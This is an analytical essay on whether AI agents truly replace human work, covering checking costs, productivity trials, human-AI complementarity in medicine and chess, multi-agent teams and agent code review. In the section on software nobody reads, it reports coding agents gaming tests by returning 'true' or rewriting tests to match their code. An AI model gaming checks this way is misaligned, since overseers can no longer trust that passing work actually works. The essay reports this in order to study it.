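*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) describes the substitution myth as the belief that automation can replace human activities "without otherwise affecting the operation of the system", the wording that Bradshaw and colleagues quote. The myth is wrong about the work around the task, so someone can reject it even if they think a machine does the task itself perfectly.

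Suppose an analyst spends eight hours a month on a report about why customers cancel. While reading the complaints, the analyst notices that one warehouse keeps sending the wrong size, and mentions it to the manager at lunch. An agent may write the report just as well, but somebody has to tell it which customers count as cancelled and check its figures, and perhaps nobody notices the warehouse's mistake. Christoffersen and Woods thought that people contribute a great deal in this way, and that many automated systems perform adequately only because the people working with them resourcefully make up for machines that communicate poorly.

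Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, made the same criticism of the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", the MABA-MABA of the title. Automation "transforms human practice", but these lists assume that tasks stay the same after engineers divide them, so counting who does what cannot reveal the change. *Detecting Occurrences of the "Substitution Myth"* gives engineers a template based on this point, in which moving a task to a machine also creates the task of supervising the machine.

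According to the law of stretched systems, people will use the time saved to do more work or to do it faster. For example, a manager who used to get one report a month asks for one a week, or one for every region.

The law can't hold everywhere. A company needs only one payroll a month, so an agent that prepares it faster should lead to less work or fewer staff. The law is more plausible for things such as software and research, which people have always wanted more of than they could afford.

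### Human time per task

A simple formula shows how much time the analyst's company could save. Let s be the hours a person spends specifying the task, c the hours spent checking the result, r the hours a person needs to do the task by hand, and q the agent's success rate. If a person redoes every failed task from scratch, the average human time per task is

T = s + c + (1 − q)r

Suppose the report takes half an hour to specify, an hour and a half to check and eight hours to do by hand.

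| Agent's success rate | Specifying | Checking | Redoing failures | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 |

The agent saves time only if its success rate is above (s + c)/r, which is 25% here. Even with a perfect agent, the task would take two hours, so the analyst can become at most four times as productive. Once the agent succeeds 90% of the time, cutting an hour from the checking would save more than making the agent perfect.

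If the company keeps the analyst on full time and asks for more reports, as the law of stretched systems predicts, the analyst finishes 14 reports in a 40-hour week instead of five. The analyst works as long as before, but now spends most of the week checking (21 hours) and specifying (7 hours), and about 11 hours redoing the agent's failures.

The formula is a rough estimate that can be too high or too low. Human work often needs checking too, so a fair comparison would count only the extra checking. The company could also send a failed report back to the agent instead of giving it to the analyst. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the average would be s + c/q, or 3.5 hours instead of 6. But failures are often not independent. METR's repeated runs showed that an agent fails some tasks every time, and retrying those only adds more checking.

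### Failures that checking misses

The formula also assumes that checking catches every failure. Suppose it catches only a share d of them, and a missed failure eventually costs L hours, counting the repair and any other harm. The average then becomes

T = s + c + (1 − q)(d × r + (1 − d) × L)

Suppose the analyst catches 70% of the failures, and each missed one creates 40 hours of extra work because the company has changed its returns policy based on a wrong figure. With an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the average time per report, including that extra work, rises from 2.8 hours to about 3.8. But the analyst's timesheet shows an average of only 2.6 hours, because the analyst doesn't redo reports that seem fine. A company that tracks only the time spent on reports would therefore mistake careless checking for a gain in productivity.

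People may catch fewer than 70% of failures. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people judging a web agent's answers accepted 11 of the 24 wrong ones. At that rate, the average would be 4.3 hours, still well below eight. The saving would disappear only if each missed failure added about 120 hours.

### Trials with programmers

Programming has the best experiments on how much time AI saves. In a trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers picked tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). If AI saved the developers time writing code, they lost more than that on other parts of the tasks.

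That result is out of date, since it concerns the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), while 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures very weak evidence of the size of the effect and thinks the true time saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with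 AI but twenty without it.

Agents also made the time spent on a task harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. A task can take an agent all afternoon but need only 20 minutes of its user's attention, and the formula should use the 20 minutes.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of selection by giving everyone the same task and varying only the model. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). Those who had Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the gain from using a newer model, not the whole gain from using AI. The task is also unusually easy to check, since anyone can time a script,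 so a better model may save less time on work that takes an expert an hour to judge.

### Review by colleagues

In many jobs one person produces the work and another checks it. A programmer who passes on an agent's code without reading it saves time, but a colleague then has to do all the checking, which takes longer the worse the code is. A trial that times only the programmer would not count the colleague's extra time.

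Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for such effects in records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code submissions, finished assignments and calendar entries. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the study compared firms that had adopted them with firms that hadn't yet. The comparison is fair if the two groups would otherwise have developed alike. No test can fully confirm this, but it is plausible because security checks and legal approval delay adoption much longer in some firms than in others, for reasons unrelated to growth.

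After adopting coding agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The amount of work that reached the finished product rose too little to distinguish from chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The pieces of finished work didn't get bigger. But reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

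A software team might write 20 changes a week and have time to review 22. If AI agents raise the number written by 30%, to 26, the team can still finish only 22, a gain of 10%, and the review queue grows by four every week. If each change also takes longer to review, even the 10% gain may disappear. The team could finish more changes by hiring reviewers, reviewing less carefully or giving some of the reviewing to AI systems.

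Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment, and they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in the total workforce of firms that adopted agents. These firms didn't have many fewer people or much more finished software, which is good evidence against the idea that faster coding simply replaces programmers' time. But the data end in March 2026, and today's agents are considerably better. Better code needs fewer revisions, so the queue could shrink even if the number of changes keeps growing.

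### Software flaws and scientific papers

AI agents have become very good at finding security flaws in software, but reviewing and fixing them has not kept up. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total was marked as fixed.

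For each report, a maintainer must confirm that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, and change the program without breaking anything that depends on it. Some of the 4,866 flaws were presumably recent, and some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, so the true share fixed is probably higher. The reports are still useful because a maintainer can deal with the most dangerous flaws first, but users are no safer until somebody writes the fix and they install it.

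Scientific publishing has a similar queue. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions then rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

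This is close to what the law of stretched systems predicts. Researchers who can write a paper in less time have generally written more papers. Each author saves time, but moderators have twice as many papers to look at, and so do readers deciding which ones to read. Limiting how many papers each author can submit has a limited effect when more people are submitting.

### Steps that AI has not sped up

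An organisation can make one part of its work much faster without speeding up the whole as much. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude writes much of the code while the engineer directs and reviews it. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa calculates that, if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

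The arithmetic behind such limits is simple. If a share a of the work goes k times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

times as fast. Suppose coding is half of a researcher's work and agents make it eight times as fast. Research then goes 1.8 times as fast, and even if coding took no time at all it would go only twice as fast.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the ratio was 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though it fell to 1.4 when they included other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts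 for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and results.

Lines of code and benchmark scores measure different things, so we can't use the eightfold and twofold increases to calculate how much of the research is still slow. But we would expect a gap in this direction if important steps still run at human speed. METR also reported that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

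It's not publicly known which steps hold Anthropic back most. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did publish its conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

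A slow step limits progress only until agents can do it too. In the example, if agents learned to do another 30% of the researcher's work eight times as fast, research would go 3.3 times as fast instead of 1.8 times. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that autonomous contributions to training could come soon. Slow steps do limit progress, but that is no reason to expect that people will always do them.

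### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics is the hardest case for critics of the substitution myth, because a computer can do most of the checking. An AI system or a person writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Without this kind of check, referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and reported that they were 99% certain of it. With a formal proof, a person spends almost no time checking the argument, and the program catches every error in it unless the program itself has a bug.

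In the formula, c falls to nearly zero. The agent's success rate also matters much less, because the program rejects failed attempts and the agent can try again without taking an hour of anyone's time. Almost all the remaining human time is s.

Specifying what to prove can be difficult. A proof-checking program confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is the one they meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this could end up with a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A definition can also be so loose that something trivial satisfies it, in which case a proof that such a thing exists is correct but worthless.

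A proof that OpenAI released on 26 October 2026 established that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a rigorous definition, so whether the object in the formal proof is the theory they had in mind was a serious question that takes expert judgement to answer. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, within five weeks of its release, which is a small amount of checking for a result of this size.

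The committee also dealt with credit. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on. A proof checker can't detect missing credit, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it.

The other job left for people is to understand the proof. Twenty-five Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

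Mathematicians held the medallists' view of the job long before machines could do it, so the medallists were probably not redefining it in response. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that mathematicians are really trying to advance human understanding of mathematics. When people had to find the proofs, they usually gained a good deal of that understanding along the way. Now they may have to get it afterwards, by studying a proof that nobody has yet explained. The machine has created this work, as Dekker and Woods would expect.

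How much of this work is necessary depends on why someone wants the theorem. An engineer who needs a guarantee that an algorithm always finishes in time can rely on a computer-checked proof without understanding it. The machine has then replaced nearly all of the mathematician's work, though someone must still check that the theorem is the right one. It has replaced much less for someone who wants to know why the theorem is true.

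### When a machine does save nearly all the time

Human time per task can fall almost to zero in several cases. One is when results are easy to check, as with formal proofs. This is also why a programmer can let an agent try a hundred ways to speed up a script. Another is when errors do little harm. A firm that uses AI to caption recordings of its internal meetings can tolerate a few wrong words, so nobody needs to read the captions first.

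The formula shows when it makes sense to stop checking. Without any checking, the average cost is s + (1 − q)L, because the company pays the full cost of every failure. Compared with perfect checking, this is cheaper whenever

L < r + c / (1 − q)

When an agent succeeds at the analyst's report 90% of the time, checking its work is worthwhile only if missing a failure would lose more than 23 hours. At a 99% success rate, the threshold rises to 158 hours. So as agents improve, a sensible company will check less of their work, except where a failure would be very damaging. This weakens the idea that automation always leaves people with as much to do as before.

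A company may also stop checking for worse reasons, such as a deadline or a backlog. Its timesheets will show the same time saved either way, but the errors may harm customers or colleagues. The company needs to know the agent's success rate to decide whether checking is worthwhile, and it learns that rate largely by checking. If it stops altogether, it may not notice when an updated model or a change in the data makes the agent worse. Checking a random sample of one report in 20 would take less than five minutes per report, averaged over all reports, and would give the company some chance of noticing such a decline.

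## Whether people still add to the result

People who check a machine's work remove errors, but they also replace right answers with wrong ones, so someone can spend an hour on the work and leave it worse. The calculations about checking included only the errors removed.

Complementarity means that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. Interdependence does not guarantee it. If a hospital requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis, an AI system depends on the doctor to complete the work, but a doctor who often replaces correct diagnoses with incorrect ones makes the results worse. Choudhuri and colleagues point out that calling an AI system a teammate does not establish that the team will perform well.

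*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess, gives formulas for two benefits of working together. P(H) is how well the human performs alone, P(A) is how well the AI performs alone, and P(H + A) is how well they perform together:

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is positive if a person does better with the AI than alone. Synergy is positive only if the two together also do better than the AI alone, so synergy is the measure of complementarity.

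### Knowing when to overrule the machine

Take a machine that is right 95% of the time. In 10% of cases a person sets its answer aside, decides afresh, and is right in half of them. If the machine would have been right in 95% of those cases too, overall accuracy falls by 4.5 percentage points, to 90.5%. In general,

change in accuracy = share of cases taken over × (person's accuracy on them − machine's accuracy on them)

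The person's accuracy on the other cases does not matter, so someone who is less accurate than the machine overall can still improve the result by choosing well when to step in. But they must also be more accurate than the machine in the cases they take. If the 10% included every one of the machine's errors, the machine would be right in half of those cases. A person who was also right in half would add nothing, but one who was right in 80% would raise overall accuracy to 98%. So the person must have information or skill that the machine lacks, and must know when to use it.

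In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI system's answers with its sources and could change their own. The published counts also show how the system would have done alone.

| | Correct answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
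| Doctors after seeing the AI's answers | 608 | 82.6% |
| AI alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Always choosing the better of the two answers | 692 | 94.0% |

The doctors had something to add, because they were right in 48 cases where the AI was wrong, and they kept their answer in 31 of those. But in 61 cases they did not replace their own wrong answer with the AI's correct one, so the AI alone would have done better overall.

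The sources did not reliably help the doctors choose. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought a source supported the AI gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support. The difference is large, though the numbers are small.

### Two meta-analyses

The best-known evidence on complementarity is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

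The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

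Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since covered generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Their October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the first analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

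The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, since most of the others never tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because the better of two measured scores is partly luck, especially in a small experiment. Even so, there is no sign that generative AI has produced complementarity on average. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so few of the experiments can have used the strongest models of 2026, and a stronger model makes it harder for the combination to do better than either the person or the AI alone.

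### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine has some of the most careful trials. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an influential one from 2024 by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in which fifty doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Having access barely helped, and GPT-4 alone did far better than either group.

One possible explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to use it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate. The doctor and the AI were each supposed to assess the case independently, and the AI then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors did better with it, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. But the AI did not always follow its instructions. When the doctor went first, the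 AI's opinion appeared from the transcripts to draw on the doctor's answer, which would make it less useful as a second opinion.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, and harder cases about kidney disease. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

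| AI system | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 trial | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors alone |
| GPT-4 set up to collaborate (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |
| GPT-5 (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The trials scored answers differently, so figures can be compared only within a row. In each row, AI helped the doctors but did at least as well alone. The difference between the collaborative workflows and the AI alone was not statistically significant, so a good design may have removed most of the loss from involving doctors without producing a gain.

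In the kidney trial, the doctors' main mistake was rejecting good advice. When they started with a wrong answer and GPT-5 suggested the right one, they corrected themselves in only 85 of 178 cases. Bad advice did little harm, changing only one of 69 correct answers to a wrong one.

### Nurses given misleading predictions

Bad advice did much more harm in an experiment that Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. Each of the 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient. For some cases they saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, the AI's notes on the relevant data, or both.

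Compared with working without AI, participants performed 53–67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. The notes made little difference when a prediction was also shown. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo thought it had overridden everything else.

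The algorithm did poorly on some cases that participants found easy without it, so the two had complementary strengths. But participants consistently got those same cases wrong when they saw the algorithm's misleading predictions. A person who would judge a case correctly alone may therefore miss the algorithm's error after seeing its answer. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they had to think for themselves first, though they also liked the tool less.

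Morey and colleagues conclude that developers should test people and AI together, with good, mediocre and poor predictions, and should not average the results. A tool that rarely misleads people could raise the average and still cause a few disasters. Most of the participants were students. Experienced nurses might have resisted the bad predictions better, but only 12 took part, too few to show much about this.

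### Chess

Computer chess shows what can happen to a partnership as the machine keeps improving. In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player uses a chess program. In "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and programs outperformed the best programs, as Shoresh (2024) recounts in *Modeling the Centaur*. The players said they could tell where they were better than their program, even though it was stronger than any human.

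People could still add something in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning a game by finding a flaw in a published line of play. The programs of the time favoured the line because it won a pawn, but it led to a certain draw. Edwards found a different move that led to a won endgame, too far ahead for the programs to find.

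Stronger programs based on neural networks then made such discoveries very rare. Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. One of the two losing opponents apparently entered the wrong move by mistake, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all their games. Only one of the other 120 games was won in the ordinary way, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022).

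These draws do not prove that the people added nothing. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so there is hardly any room for a better result at this level, and no program played in the championship alone for comparison. But the players' own contributions had almost stopped deciding games, and their work had changed. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* cites research on tournaments where, once strong programs were available, ordinary chess ability predicted results less well and skill at choosing and tuning the programs began to matter.

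Shoresh found that a weaker partner may still add to the result. Shoresh paired a very strong program with one trained to imitate human moves, and the pair showed a high potential to beat either program alone. But someone or something has to choose which partner's move to play, and Shoresh notes that this is harder when one partner is much stronger.

### How a helpful reviewer becomes a net loss

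As a machine improves, a person reviewing its work has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* calls this reviewer an "asymmetric error channel". The table shows the effect for a reviewer who fixes half of a machine's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers.

| Machine's right answers out of 10,000 | Errors the reviewer fixes | Right answers the reviewer spoils | Right answers after review |
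|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 8,600 |
| 9,000 | 500 | 450 | 9,050 |
| 9,500 | 250 | 475 | 9,275 |
| 9,900 | 50 | 495 | 9,455 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but makes the results worse overall once the machine is right more than about 91% of the time. With the best machine, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than one right answer in 200 to improve the results, even before counting the time review takes.

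A sensible reviewer would presumably intervene less as the machine improved. This limits the damage, but a reviewer who nearly always defers to the machine will also fix fewer of its errors. The meta-analyses fit this argument, since the losses in the 2024 analysis came from tasks where the AI was better than the person. AI now outperforms most people at a growing number of tasks, so we should expect more cases like the hotel reviews and fewer like the birds.

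### What the experiments leave out

The experiments mostly test one way of working together. In the 2024 meta-analysis, about 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but other differences between the experiments could explain this.

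Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, blame the design of the tools. They distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers, which work without oversight, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, which are useful only to people with the relevant expertise. They argue that a tool built to automate a task but not good enough to do so also works badly as a collaboration tool. Their example is CheXpert, an AI system that reads chest scans. It outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists in one experiment, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They often overrode it when it was confident and deferred to it when it was not. CheXpert could not use the patient's history or discuss a disagreement, so a radiologist could only accept or reject its answer.

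Autor and Manyika describe the head-up display, which shows pilots their plane's speed and direction in their line of sight as they fly. They report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres with these displays than with automatic landing. They also cite a study of 2,133 medical cases in which doctors and AI together diagnosed 15–20% more cases correctly than AI alone. So complementarity is possible in medicine, though most trials haven't found it.

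Autor and Manyika recommend collaboration only for work that machines can't yet fully automate. They say it would be ridiculous to collaborate with a car's automatic transmission. They expected most expert work to remain beyond full automation for most of the next decade, but that looks less likely now than it did in August 2025.

People can also contribute by giving a machine information it lacks, without anyone having to choose between their judgement and the machine's. Nurses often notice that a patient has turned pale or seems slightly confused before the vital signs change. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a warning system called CONCERN that uses the worries nurses record about their patients.

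Setting goals is the same kind of contribution, and most experiments cannot measure it. The researchers choose the question and already know the answer, so a participant gets no credit for noticing that it is the wrong question. The client who gave the contractor a one-line brief would score nothing on such a test, even though nobody else could say what kind of kitchen the family wanted. Written medical cases also leave out the work of finding the relevant facts. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat the human comparison group in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the tasks were realistic and the doctors experienced.

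Average accuracy also counts all errors equally. The reviewer of the best machine in the table spoils about ten right answers for every error fixed, but is still worth having if the errors fixed are, on average, more than ten times as harmful as the ones introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues say that people may be worth keeping for this reason. But reviewers help in this way only if they catch the rare, serious errors, and the participants in the nursing experiment did worst when the algorithm was most wrong.

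### A study that could decide

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that medicine should compare doctors with AI to doctors without it. This is reasonable where the law requires a doctor to make the decision. But the comparison measures only how much AI helps doctors, so it cannot show whether a doctor with AI does better than AI alone.

A better study would follow a whole area of work for several months, such as a company's refunds and complaints, where most mistakes are reversible. It would randomly assign cases to four arrangements:

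- People work without AI.
- An AI agent works alone from a standard brief.
- People set the agent's goals and give it information, but do not review its decisions.
- People do all of that and also review each decision.

Comparing the second arrangement with the third would show what people add by setting goals and supplying information, and comparing the third with the fourth would show what they add by reviewing. The people would need practice with the agent first. The researchers would also have to repeat the study with newer models, since a reviewer who improves one model's results may make the next model's worse.

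Choosing which outcome to measure is harder. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that the outcomes that matter most, such as deaths, are often the hardest to attribute to AI. For refunds, the researchers could count the total cost of mistakes, including customers who leave, instead of the share of decisions that match an answer key. Rare failures need a separate test. If a disastrous error occurs once in 10,000 cases, a trial with 10,000 cases in each arrangement would average only one in each. The researchers would have to plant such errors, as Morey and colleagues did with misleading predictions, without telling the reviewers which cases contained them.

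If the fourth arrangement cost more than the third, even with the planted failures weighted realistically, reviewing each decision would be a net loss in that job. People might still be worth keeping to set the goals. If the second arrangement did as well as the third, people wouldn't be needed even for that in work of this kind, beyond writing the standard brief.

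## Whether the other party has to be human

An agent that handles refunds without people may still need help. It could misread a policy, get stuck, or clash with another agent working on the same account. In the joint-activity view, people coordinate such work, check it, step in when it goes wrong, set its goals and answer for its results. If other AI systems can fill these roles, agents will be interdependent with one another, and people will depend on agents that don't depend on them.

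### Teams of agents

Developers already build teams of agents that divide up work. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five arrangements. One agent can produce something while another checks it against set criteria. A lead agent can hand out short subtasks and combine the results, or a coordinator can give long-lasting workers a queue of larger jobs. Agents can also react to events that a router forwards to them, or read from and write to a shared store with no agent in charge. Their weaknesses resemble those of human teams. A lead agent may fail to pass on a detail that one worker needs from another, and agents with a shared store can keep replying to each other without making progress.

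Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2025 study of seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, in which teams of agents often did little better than a single agent. About 42% of the failures came from the system's design, such as vague roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from problems between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or information that they did not share. The rest came from faulty checking or from stopping at the wrong time.

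Newer models coordinate better, though unevenly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In a team of 80, agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, and Anthropic concluded that models still need a lot of human direction in this kind of work.

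Anthropic also tested whether agents could pool information. Groups of four agents made a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four held favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held separate facts that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17–36%. Human groups have the same trouble, because people tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Machines therefore also have to build common ground, but the best ones can now do much of this without a person.

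### Software that nobody reads

One team at StrongDM, a security software company, does not allow people to write or review its code. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, the coding agents soon took shortcuts. A program that always returns "true" can pass a narrow test without doing anything useful, and an agent with access to a test can rewrite it to match the code. The team now writes "scenarios" that describe what users should be able to do, and often stores them where the agents can't reach them. A language model then judges what share of the program's runs would satisfy a user. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Jira so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour. The account shows that a company can work this way, but McCarthy gives no defect rates to show how well it works.

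Some open-source projects may already be close to this. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 84% of agent-written changes to popular projects had either no recorded review or only reviews by other agents, though some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that compulsory human review gives only an appearance of safety, because people cannot keep up with the volume and tend to approve code that looks right. Monperrus would have agents replace human reviewers for most changes, but keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

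Finding bugs is only part of a reviewer's job. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared review comments from humans and AI agents in 300 open-source projects. Over 95% of the agents' comments were about improving the code or finding defects. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the code, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. A team that drops human review needs some other way for its members to learn how their software works.

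The evidence on how well AI reviewers find bugs is mixed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. The best agent, which used Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. An agent using Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. The Opus 5 agent also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after the change was merged. But the test did not count false alarms, and agents did much worse on a large company's private code, where recognising a bug more often requires knowledge of the project.

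In a harder test, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models to judge finished code that agents had submitted as complete, half of which was wrong. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) let Claude 5.5 models run the code as well as read it, and they still accepted at least 45% of wrong changes at every effort setting. That figure is less certain, because 32 of the 55 "wrong" changes may have met the original request.

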